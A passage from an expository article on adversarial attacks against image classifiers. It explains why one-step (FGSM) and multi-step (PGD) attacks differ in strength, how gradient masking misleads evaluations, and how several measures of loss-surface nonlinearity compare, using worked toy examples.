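# Loss-surface curvature and the gap between one-step and multi-step adversarial attacks

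## One-step and multi-step attacks, and when one step is enough

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make neural networks mislabel images. Most of the experiments use three public image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

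An attack is an algorithm that searches for such an alteration. One-step attacks, which need the least computation of any useful attack, calculate one gradient, a list of how the model's error responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and then change every pixel once. Multi-step attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, which requires more computation. A classifier can resist one-step attacks well and still fail almost completely against multi-step attacks. The size of this gap depends mainly on the shape of the model's error near each image. If the error rose in a straight line as the pixels changed, an attacker would need only one gradient, but a single gradient becomes less useful as the error curves more.

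The gap matters in practice because the standard way to make a classifier robust is to attack it throughout training. Training against multi-step attacks works but takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, while training against one-step attacks often produces networks that withstand only one-step attacks. Several groups have therefore used penalties such as CURE, LLR and GradAlign to try to keep the loss nearly linear around each image.

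### The loss, the ε-box and robust accuracy

A classifier turns an image x into a score for each class. The loss ℓ(x) measures how badly those scores fit the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Ordinary training treats the loss as a function of the network's weights, with the images fixed, while an attacker fixes the weights and treats the loss as a function of the pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so the loss is a function of 3,072 numbers.

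The most common rule lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most a perturbation radius ε, written as a fraction of the 0–255 brightness scale. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The permitted images form a box around the original image x, called the ε-box, which has 2³⁰⁷² corners for a CIFAR-10 image. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens et al., 2019) defines a network as robust at x if it predicts the same class at every point in this box.

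Nobody can check that condition directly for a large network, because finding the worst point in the box is NP-hard. Researchers instead run an attack and measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a specified attack and ε. Another attack might succeed on an image where this one failed, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. Unless otherwise stated, the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights and gradients (the "white-box" setting).

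Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. With θ for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation, the defender solves

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of ( max over δ in the ε-box of ℓ(x + δ) ).

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, adversarial training attacks each batch of images, then updates the weights on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the loss at a true inner maximum gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for networks with ReLU units, whose output has kinks, and an attack finds only an approximate maximum. They report that the worst-case loss nevertheless falls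 steadily in training. If the attack lands far from the maximum, however, the theorem no longer supports the update, and the quality of the attack becomes the main worry. Each attack step also needs another backward pass through the network, so the computation needed for adversarial training grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

### The one-step attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts from the first-order, or straight-line, approximation of the loss around the clean image:

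ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_d δ_d,

where g is the gradient of the loss at x and d is the number of pixel values. Each term contains only one pixel's change, so the attacker can choose the changes separately. For a pixel with a positive gradient entry, the best permitted change is +ε; for one with a negative entry it is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. The perturbation that maximises the approximation over the whole box is therefore

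δ = ε · sign(g), with a predicted gain of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|).

FGSM solves the linearized problem exactly, using one gradient. It always moves to a corner of the box, except in pixels that would leave the valid brightness range.

The formula also explains why tiny changes to an image can raise the loss so much. The sum has one term for each pixel value, while the radius ε does not grow with the size of the image. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the predicted gain is about 96 times the average absolute gradient entry. Random noise of the same size raises the loss far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on such noise, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images.

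On MNIST, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper maxout network to 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Later work complicated this view by finding that networks that resist strong attacks have a more linear loss than ordinary ones. These findings can both be true because a linear loss is easy to exploit only when its slope is large.

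### The multi-step attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, repeats a smaller version of the same move. With step size α, the update from one point to the next is

next x = Π( current x + α · sign(gradient at current x) ).

The symbol Π stands for projection onto the nearest point in the ε-box, which means clipping any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. PGD differs from FGSM mainly in computing a new gradient at each step, so it can change direction where the loss surface curves. PGD-20 means twenty steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of size 2/255 within a radius of 8/255, and tested with up to twenty.

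PGD can end at a local maximum of the loss that is not the highest point in the box. Attackers therefore start from a random point in the box and often run the attack several times from different starts, counting the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, a 100-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 91.8% with one start and to 89.3% with twenty restarts.

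To find out how much a local maximum might miss, Mądry and colleagues took individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended at many different places, about as far apart as random points in the box, but the loss values there were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. The evidence is good for the networks they studied, which were trained either normally or against PGD, but it does not carry over to networks whose gradients are uninformative. Several published defences have since turned out to have uninformative gradients.

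### Why one step can be enough, and how it fails

If the gradient is the same everywhere in the ε-box, the linear approximation is exact, and the corner that FGSM picks is the true maximum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) state the condition in this form in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, and Qin and colleagues similarly note that PGD would need only one step on a fully linear surface.

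FGSM can be exact even when the gradient isn't constant, as long as no entry of the gradient changes sign inside the box. The loss then never falls as a pixel moves towards its chosen limit, whatever the values of the other pixels, so the FGSM corner still maximizes the loss within the box. Logistic regression is an example. Its loss is a curved function of a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of the gradient varies, but the signs of its entries follow the weights and don't change. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for this model.

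When gradient signs do change inside the box, one step can fail because it goes in the wrong direction, or because it goes in a useful direction and travels too far (an overshoot). A loss with only two pixels shows both. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels in units of ε, so that each lies between −1 and 1, and let the change in loss be

0.2a + b − 3ab.

The gradient is (0.2 − 3b, 1 − 3a), which equals (0.2, 1) at the clean image, where a = b = 0. Both entries are positive, so FGSM goes to the corner (1, 1). The predicted gain is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, but the actual change is 0.2 + 1 − 3 = −1.8, so the attacked image is easier for the model than the clean one. The error comes entirely from the product term −3ab, which doesn't affect the gradient at the starting point.

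PGD with a step of 0.25 begins the same way and then turns:

| Steps taken | Position (a, b) | Gradient there | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.2, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (−0.55, 0.25) | +0.11 |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | (−1.3, 1) | +0.50 |
| 3 | (−0.25, 0.75) | (−2.05, 1.75) | +1.26 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 1) | (−2.8, 2.5) | +2.40 |
| 5 | (−0.75, 1) | (−2.8, 3.25) | +3.10 |
| 6 | (−1, 1) | (−2.8, 4) | +3.80 |

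After one step, the gradient entry for a is negative, so PGD starts decreasing a. At the fourth step b reaches its limit, and projection keeps it there. The sixth step reaches (−1, 1), where the gain is +3.8. This is the true maximum, because the loss is linear in each pixel when the other is fixed, so its largest value must be at a corner, and the other three corners give −1.8, +2.2 and −4.2.

FGSM's step here is both too long and in the wrong direction. Along the FGSM direction, where a and b both equal some number t, the change in loss is 1.2t − 3t². It peaks at +0.12 when t = 0.2, falls back to zero at t = 0.4 and is negative beyond that, so a step of length 1 is five times too long. Shortening the step to 0.2 would still gain only +0.12 out of a possible +3.8, because a should decrease, but FGSM increases it since the gradient at the clean image has a small positive entry for a.

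Random restarts also help in this example. If PGD starts at (0.5, −0.5), it reaches the corner (1, −1) in two steps and stays there, with a gain of +2.2. Only a run from a different start can reach the gain of +3.8.

Both failures occur in real networks. For direction, Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations whose inner product with the gradient at the clean image is negative, and found that the correlation with the gradient weakens as the perturbation grows. Overshoot appears most clearly in networks that have undergone one-step adversarial training. In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues measured such a network's accuracy under FGSM perturbations of different lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise describes how FGSM training can create a new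 decision boundary along the direction of the perturbation, after which small perturbations are more effective than large ones.

### The measured gap in ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured the gap in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, the paper that introduced CURE. They trained a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image network) on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then for 20 more epochs (passes over the data) on images attacked with DeepFool, an iterative method that moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary. The accuracies before and after the extra training, at ε = 4/255, were as follows.

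| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

For the ordinary network, the gap between FGSM and PGD-20 is almost 38 percentage points. Someone who tested it with FGSM alone would conclude that it resists attack on more than a third of images, when it resists on practically none. After fine-tuning, the gap is 4.1 points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the change to a large fall in the curvature of the loss, measured by its second derivatives with respect to the pixels (the Hessian). They note the mild paradox that the fine-tuned network is much harder to fool overall, yet FGSM fools it almost as often as PGD-20 does.

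Ordinary networks are easy to break, and the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks on them is large. Their gradients are informative, since even a single step fools the model on most images, but a few more steps do a lot more damage.

Multi-step adversarial training gives a much smaller gap and much higher accuracy, but it does not eliminate the gap. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM at ε = 8/255, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The gap between FGSM and PGD-20 is about ten points, more than twice that of the fine-tuned ResNet-18. The loss can curve more across a wider box, which probably explains part of the difference, but the two experiments also used different architectures and training schedules.

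Networks trained against a one-step attack can remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an even mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut its error on FGSM images, the attack used in training, from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that at large ε, networks trained on FGSM images had no robustness to PGD. At small ε, where the loss is often close to linear across the allowed perturbations, FGSM found nearly the same adversarial images as PGD and was a reasonable attack to train against.

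Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why the failure comes from the training objective itself. One-step adversarial training minimises the loss at the FGSM point. Training can do this by lowering the loss throughout the ε-box, as the designer intends, or by curving the loss surface so strongly near the data that the gradient leads FGSM to a low-loss point while high-loss points remain elsewhere in the box. The objective does not distinguish between these two solutions, because the network's own weights determine which point FGSM reaches.

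They looked for this second kind of solution in an Inception v3 network (a large ImageNet classifier) that Kurakin and colleagues had trained against a one-step attack with ε up to 16/256. On 1,000 test images, they compared one-step perturbations with those of an iterative attack. If the loss were linear, the two would coincide. The average cosine between them was only 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one, so in the trained network the two perturbations were nearly orthogonal. The trained network also had larger gradients, with an average norm of 0.17 against 0.10 for the ordinary network, which rules out the explanation that its loss was simply too flat to give useful gradients.

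The most informative test uses perturbations made on another model. An attacker who can compute a network's own gradients should do at least as well as one who has to use another model's. This held for the ordinary Inception v3, where one-step perturbations produced an error rate of 69.6% when computed from its own gradient and 43.8% when computed from an Inception v4's. On the one-step-trained network the order reversed, with error rates of 26.6% from its own gradient and 36.3% from the Inception v4's. Tramèr and colleagues also found that taking a small random step before computing the gradient was enough to move away from the sharpest curvature and made the one-step attack considerably stronger.

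This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model resists gradient attacks because its gradients are misleading or useless, although adversarial examples still exist nearby. The gap between one-step and multi-step attacks can then be even larger than for an ordinary network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and got 86.7% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD, because of a sudden collapse during training called catastrophic overfitting. An FGSM accuracy that high should raise suspicion by itself. In this state it can exceed the accuracy on clean images, which means that the FGSM perturbations help the model, as the move to (1, 1) did in the two-pixel example.

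### Why a small gap does not show robustness

Similar results under FGSM and PGD do not show that a network is robust. The simplest counterexample is logistic regression, for which one step is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. More steps could not find a better perturbation, so the gap is zero even though the model has almost no robustness. A small gap shows that the one-step attack is about as strong as a multi-step attack of the same family, but it does not measure how much accuracy is left under either.

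The gap can also be small because both attacks fail. FGSM and PGD normally climb the same cross-entropy loss using the same kind of gradient, so whatever spoils the gradient at the clean image may weaken both. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe one way this happens. When a network assigns the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any prediction. They examined a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues in which nearly every gradient entry vanished in this way. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under a strong multi-step attack on the cross-entropy loss, at ε = 0.031. A different set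 of attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. FGSM on the same loss would have had the same vanished gradient, so the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks would presumably have been small, wrongly suggesting that the defence was robust.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from the defence's design. These defences used operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, or very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. Using attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

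They also listed warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradient beat attacks with it.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to fool the model every time.
- Random sampling in the ε-box finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger ε does not increase the attack's success.

The sign about one-step attacks is that they outperform iterative attacks. Iterative attacks should always be at least as strong, so if they are weaker, they have probably become stuck. This sign would not flag the one-step-trained networks described above, where PGD beats FGSM by a wide margin and FGSM's results are unreliable.

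Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, and later papers found cases it misses. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) shows that the defence Parametric Noise Injection has none of the five signs but still fails against an attack that averages the gradient over many random draws. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences whose robustness earlier tests had overestimated, and which also pass the comparison of FGSM with PGD. Their gradients are usable, but one term of the attacker's loss dominates the other and pulls the search in a poor direction.

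Croce and Hein standardised the attack with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning by the user. It has been a common benchmark for robust accuracy since 2020. Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting at 2ε and halving it when progress stalls. Croce and Hein identify ordinary PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as frequent causes of bad estimates, so one version uses cross-entropy and the other uses a loss that does not change when the class scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the model's output scores, so it does not depend on the gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

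The variety of attacks matters because a model can resist one attack and have no defence against another. One CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues had 89.48% accuracy at ε = 8/255 under 100-step PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% with the rescaling-invariant loss. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop was more than ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD changed little, to 44.04%, which is some evidence that its robustness does not depend on masked gradients. Like any other attack, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence.

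## Four ways to measure local nonlinearity

Robust accuracy measures how often an attack succeeds, but it does not describe the loss surface that makes one attack stronger than another. Researchers who study the gap between FGSM and PGD also measure the surface, usually with the curvature profile, the linearity error γ, gradient alignment or PertAlign. Another measure, from the training method ELLE, takes less compute. All of these measures agree when the loss is exactly linear within the ε-box. Otherwise they can differ sharply, because they compare different points and some ignore the size of the gradient.

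The two-pixel loss from the previous section is a convenient test case. It changes by 0.2a + b − 3ab, with a and b in units of ε. FGSM moves to (1, 1) and lowers the loss by 1.8, while the true maximum, at (−1, 1), raises it by 3.8.

### The curvature profile

The Hessian H is a square table of second derivatives. Its entry for pixels i and j is the rate at which the gradient entry for pixel i changes as pixel j changes. Near the clean image,

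ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g·δ is the straight-line term that FGSM maximises and δᵀHδ adds up Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs of pixels. An eigenvector of H is a direction in which a small move changes the gradient only along that same direction, and its eigenvalue is the rate of change. The loss bends upwards along a direction with a positive eigenvalue and downwards along one with a negative eigenvalue. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the sorted list of eigenvalues the curvature profile. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 entries.

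In the two-pixel example, the eigenvalues are −3 along the diagonal (1, 1) and +3 along (−1, 1). FGSM's corner is on the first diagonal, where the curvature term subtracts 3 from the predicted gain of 1.2. The true maximum is on the second, where it adds 3 to a predicted gain of 0.8.

The full Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has about 9.4 million entries, and nobody needs to write it out. The product of H with any direction z follows from two gradients:

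Hz ≈ ( ∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x) ) / h.

This is a finite difference with step h. Standard eigenvalue routines need only such products, each of which requires one new gradient, but computing all 3,072 eigenvalues still takes thousands of gradients per image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the profile over 100 random test images and found only a few large eigenvalues. Because it takes so much computation, the profile serves as a diagnostic tool for a sample of images, and the training penalty in CURE instead uses gradient changes along selected directions.

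### Why the scale matters

The finite difference saves computation, and its step h also sets the distance between the points where the two gradients are taken. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deliberately kept h finite because curvature at a single point may have little to do with the loss at the distances an attacker moves the input.

In a ReLU network, an exact Hessian at the clean image cannot detect the downward bending that makes FGSM overshoot, however strongly the loss bends down further out. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network's class scores (its logits) are piecewise linear in the pixels. Almost every image lies inside a linear piece, where the second derivatives of the logits are exactly zero. The cross-entropy loss still has some curvature there, which comes from converting scores into probabilities. This curvature is never negative,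 because cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores.

In a one-pixel example, the loss changes by t − 3·max(0, t − 0.3), where t is the perturbation in units of ε and runs from −1 to 1. The loss rises with slope 1 until t = 0.3, then falls with slope −2. FGSM steps to t = 1 and lowers the loss by 1.1, although stopping at t = 0.3 would have raised it by 0.3. The second derivative at the clean image is zero. A finite difference of the gradient, taken toward positive t with step h, is 0 for h = 0.1, −6 for h = 0.5 and −3 for h = 1. The slope changes by the same amount in the last two cases, but dividing by h makes the loss look half as curved at h = 1. Curvature values from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same h.

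The remaining measures do not need h, but each has a built-in scale. This scale is the radius ε for γ and gradient alignment, the length of the attack step for PertAlign, and the distance between random points in the box for ELLE's measure.

### The linearity error γ

Qin and colleagues measure the failure of the straight-line approximation directly:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ in the ε-box of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |.

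On the two-pixel loss, the error at (a, b) is |3ab|, so γ = 3, reached at all four corners. The loss is 3 below the prediction at (1, 1) and 3 above it at (−1, 1). This difference matters a great deal to an attacker, but γ doesn't capture it because the definition takes the absolute value.

Finding the maximum is an optimisation problem much like the attack itself. Qin and colleagues run 50 steps of PGD on the error, using the Adam optimiser (which adapts the step for each pixel) with a step size of 0.1. Computing γ therefore takes about fifty gradients per image, more than most attacks used in adversarial training. The search may also miss the true maximum, so any reported γ is a lower bound.

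One advantage of γ is that it has the same units as the loss. Qin and colleagues tracked it while training a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a large image network, against PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It was on the order of 10 with one or two attack steps and 0.1 with four or more. A misclassified image always has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, and a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has one of 2.3. An error near 10 therefore makes the linear prediction useless somewhere in the box, while an error near 0.1 is small compared with the changes in loss that alter the predicted class.

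### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare gradients instead of loss values. Gradient alignment is the average, over images and over random points in the ε-box, of

cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ),

where each entry of η is uniform between −ε and ε. The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Each random draw costs one gradient beyond the gradient at the clean image, and there is no inner search. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose the measure because a constant gradient makes FGSM optimal.

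The alignment of the two-pixel loss averages about 0.30 over the whole box, but the cosine is 0.89 at the corner (−1, −1) and −0.73 at FGSM's corner (1, 1).

In high dimensions, an average over random points can miss the direction that matters. If the loss is quadratic, the average squared change in the gradient is ε²/3 times the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which weights all directions equally. Random points are also only about 58% as far from the image as corners are. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so when only a few eigenvalues are large, random points are barely displaced from the image along the directions in which the loss bends most.

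Gradient alignment can be almost exactly 1 even when FGSM lowers the loss. For example, suppose an artificial loss on 3,072 pixels changes by s − 3s², where s is the average pixel change in units of ε. Every gradient entry is positive at the clean image, so FGSM moves to s = 1 and lowers the loss by 2. The gradient reverses only beyond s = 1/6. At a random point, the positive and negative pixel changes almost cancel, and s is typically within about 0.01 of zero. The gradient there almost always has the same direction as at the clean image, so gradient alignment is 1 to many decimal places.

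### PertAlign

PertAlign, short for perturbation alignment, replaces the random point with the attacked one. Teymourian and colleagues define it as

cos( ∇ℓ(x′), ∇ℓ(x′ + δ) ),

where x′ is the image after an optional random start and δ is the one-step perturbation. The step has length α in a direction v, normally the sign of the first gradient. These two gradients are also the first two that a PGD attack with the same step would compute. In Teymourian and colleagues' plain reading, a high value means that one-step and multi-step attacks produce similar perturbations, and a low value means that they produce very different ones. On the two-pixel loss, without a random start and with a full step of ε, PertAlign is −0.73.

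This measure adds almost no computation to one-step adversarial training. Building the attack already requires the first gradient, and extending the weight update's backward pass on the attacked image one layer further, to the pixels, gives the second. Teymourian and colleagues use the measure to watch for catastrophic overfitting during training. On a finished network, it requires two gradients per image, the same as gradient alignment with a single random draw.

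Teymourian and colleagues compared the two cosines and found that gradient alignment was often higher, which they attribute to the high curvature of adversarial directions. The gap between the two closed during catastrophic overfitting, which suggests that the loss was then bending in almost every direction. Random points therefore do detect the problem in real networks in that state, unlike in the 3,072-pixel loss above.

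### What the cosine leaves out

A one-pixel example shows that FGSM can succeed even when the loss is nonlinear. Suppose that changing the pixel by a, with a between −1 and 1, changes the loss by a + 0.45a². The loss departs from its linear approximation by at most γ = 0.45, nearly half the predicted gain of 1. But the slope, 1 + 0.9a, stays between 0.1 and 1.9. Because it is always positive, FGSM's step to a = 1 reaches the true maximum, a gain of 1.45, and both cosines equal 1.

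A lemma by Teymourian and colleagues explains why. After a short step αv the gradient is approximately g + αHv. Part of Hv is parallel to g and only makes the gradient longer or shorter. The rest, written (Hv)⊥, is at right angles to g and turns it, through an angle of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖. Since the cosine of a small angle φ is about 1 − φ²/2,

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖².

With a single pixel, no direction is perpendicular to the gradient, so the formula gives 1 however curved the loss is. The same is true of gradient alignment, which uses random noise in place of the attack step. Teymourian and colleagues show that when the step follows the raw gradient, 1 − PertAlign is at most about α²/2 times the square of the largest absolute eigenvalue, which links the measure to the curvature profile.

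The lemma is accurate only for short steps. On the two-pixel loss with a step of 0.01ε, it predicts a misalignment of 0.00027, and the exact figure is 0.00029. At 0.1ε, it predicts 0.027, and the exact figure is 0.057. At the full radius, it predicts 2.66, which is impossible because a cosine cannot fall below −1, and the exact figure is 1.73. The lemma helps explain what affects the cosine, but it is not a reliable way to infer curvature from a value measured at radius ε.

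The parallel part of Hv matters too, because it causes overshoot. A gradient that shrinks along its own direction eventually reverses. In the 3,072-pixel loss, Hv is entirely parallel to g, so the lemma gives a PertAlign of 1 at every step length. The measured value is 1 for any step shorter than ε/6, but then jumps to −1. A high cosine at a short step therefore does not rule out an overshoot at a longer one.

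Teymourian and colleagues use a second quantity that includes the parallel part, the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁. Here g is the first gradient, p is its sign vector, g′ is the gradient after the step and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g. For a quadratic loss, the best step length in FGSM's direction is α divided by one minus this ratio. If the ratio is 1 or more, the loss is straight or bends upwards along the step, and the best step is the longest allowed. With α equal to ε, the two-pixel loss has a ratio of −4 and a best step of ε/5, the 3,072-pixel loss has −5 and ε/6, and the loss a + 0.45a² has 1.9 and the full radius. These best steps are exact because all three losses are quadratic. Their training method, SORA, chooses its step with a modified version of the formula.

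### A measure without gradients

Gradient alignment and γ slow training when used as penalties. Both contain the gradient with respect to the pixels, which the optimiser must differentiate again with respect to the weights, a process called double backpropagation. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* that an epoch with such a penalty takes about three times as long as one of FGSM training, and they propose a measure that uses only loss values.

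It rests on an elementary property: on a linear function, the value at a point between two others is the matching weighted average of their values. The method draws two random points x_a and x_b in the ε-box and a random weight w between 0 and 1, forms the point x_c = (1 − w)x_a + w·x_b, and computes

| ℓ(x_c) − (1 − w)·ℓ(x_a) − w·ℓ(x_b) |.

The measure is the average of this error over random draws. In training, ELLE uses one draw per image and squares the error. That takes three extra forward passes and no double backpropagation.

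On the two-pixel loss, with x_a = (−1, −1), x_b = (1, 1) and w = ½, the midpoint is the clean image, where the change is 0. The changes at the endpoints are −4.2 and −1.8, which average −3, so the error is 3. The average error over all random draws is 0.22.

For a smooth loss, Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove that the error is approximately w(1 − w)/2 times the absolute second derivative along x_a − x_b. The measure is therefore an average of curvature over random directions, at roughly the scale of the box. They point out that curvature is not defined for ReLU networks, but the error is still defined, and kinks between the two points affect it.

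ELLE's penalty adds much less training time than GradAlign's. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a mid-sized network, a full training run took 5.06 minutes with FGSM alone, 6.29 minutes with ELLE's penalty and 15.89 minutes with GradAlign's. However, ELLE needs memory for three extra points per image, where earlier penalties need one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried averaging two draws, fixing w at ½, and searching for the worst w with ten PGD steps. During FGSM training, all the variants rose and fell together and differed only by a constant factor, so the ones that required more computation were no better at detecting a collapse. None of them searched for the worst pair of points, so these results do not show that a random pair is as informative as a worst-case one.

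### Where the measures disagree

The three quadratic losses give the following values, with distances in units of ε. ELLE's measure is the unsquared average, and PertAlign uses a full step without a random start.

| | 0.2a + b − 3ab | a + 0.45a² | s − 3s², 3,072 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero eigenvalues | −3, 3 | 0.9 | −0.002 |
| Linearity error γ | 3 | 0.45 | 3 |
| Gradient alignment | 0.30 | 1 | 1.00 |
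| PertAlign | −0.73 | 1 | −1 |
| ELLE's measure | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Loss change under FGSM | −1.8 | 1.45 | −2 |
| Largest possible change | 3.8 | 1.45 | 0.08 |

The last column shows that an eigenvalue alone can be misleading. A curvature of −0.002 looks negligible, but a corner of the box is about 55 times as far from the image as a point that changes one pixel by ε. The curvature term grows with the square of that distance and reaches −3. ELLE's measure is tiny and gradient alignment is 1 because random points stay close to s = 0. Both γ and PertAlign separate the middle loss, on which FGSM succeeds, from the two on which it fails. For γ, this depends on the size of the losses. If the middle loss were ten times as large, its γ would be 4.5, the highest of the three, and FGSM would still find its maximum. PertAlign would stay at 1, but the comparison favors it because it tests the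 point that FGSM reaches. Even a perfect PertAlign at the full step shows at best that FGSM has found a local maximum, and another corner could still be higher. Only γ covers the whole box, provided that its search succeeds.

The measures also differ in whether they depend on the size of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies the eigenvalues, γ and ELLE's unsquared error by ten, and the squared error by a hundred, but leaves the cosines unchanged. A network can therefore reduce its γ by flattening its loss everywhere, without reducing the linear prediction's error relative to the slope. A network can also have perfect alignment but a slope so steep that a one-step attack fools it on nearly every image, as with logistic regression on MNIST.

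Cosines become unreliable when the gradient is close to zero. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks at ε = 26/255 with a very heavy GradAlign penalty, and all three runs ended as constant classifiers with 10% accuracy, which is chance on CIFAR-10. A constant function is linear, and ELLE's measure correctly fell to zero. But the gradient misalignment, one minus the cosine, went to 1, the value for gradients at right angles, probably because the remaining gradients were too small for their directions to carry information.

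A very confident classifier poses a different difficulty, because its loss is flat near the image and steep further away. Suppose the loss is ln(1 + e^(40s − 20)), with s again the average change over 3,072 pixels. At the clean image the slope in s is about 0.00000008 and the second derivative about 0.000003, so the exact Hessian is close to zero. At the corner s = 1 the loss is 20, and so is γ. Random points stay on the plateau, so ELLE's measure is practically zero. FGSM is still exact because the slope never changes sign, and in exact arithmetic both cosines are 1. On a computer the tiny gradient may be partly or wholly lost to rounding, as in the CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein broke. The cosines are then noise or undefined, and the search for γ, which also follows gradients, may never leave the plateau and return a value near zero. A cosine or a small γ is hard to interpret without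 the size of the gradient.

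## What low curvature does and does not guarantee

Two published results partly explain how well a nearly linear loss protects an image. One relates the length of the shortest perturbation that fools the model to the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. The other uses the linearity error γ to bound how much the loss can change inside the ε-box. Both also include a separate gradient term, so curvature alone cannot determine whether an image is safe.

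### The shortest fooling perturbation

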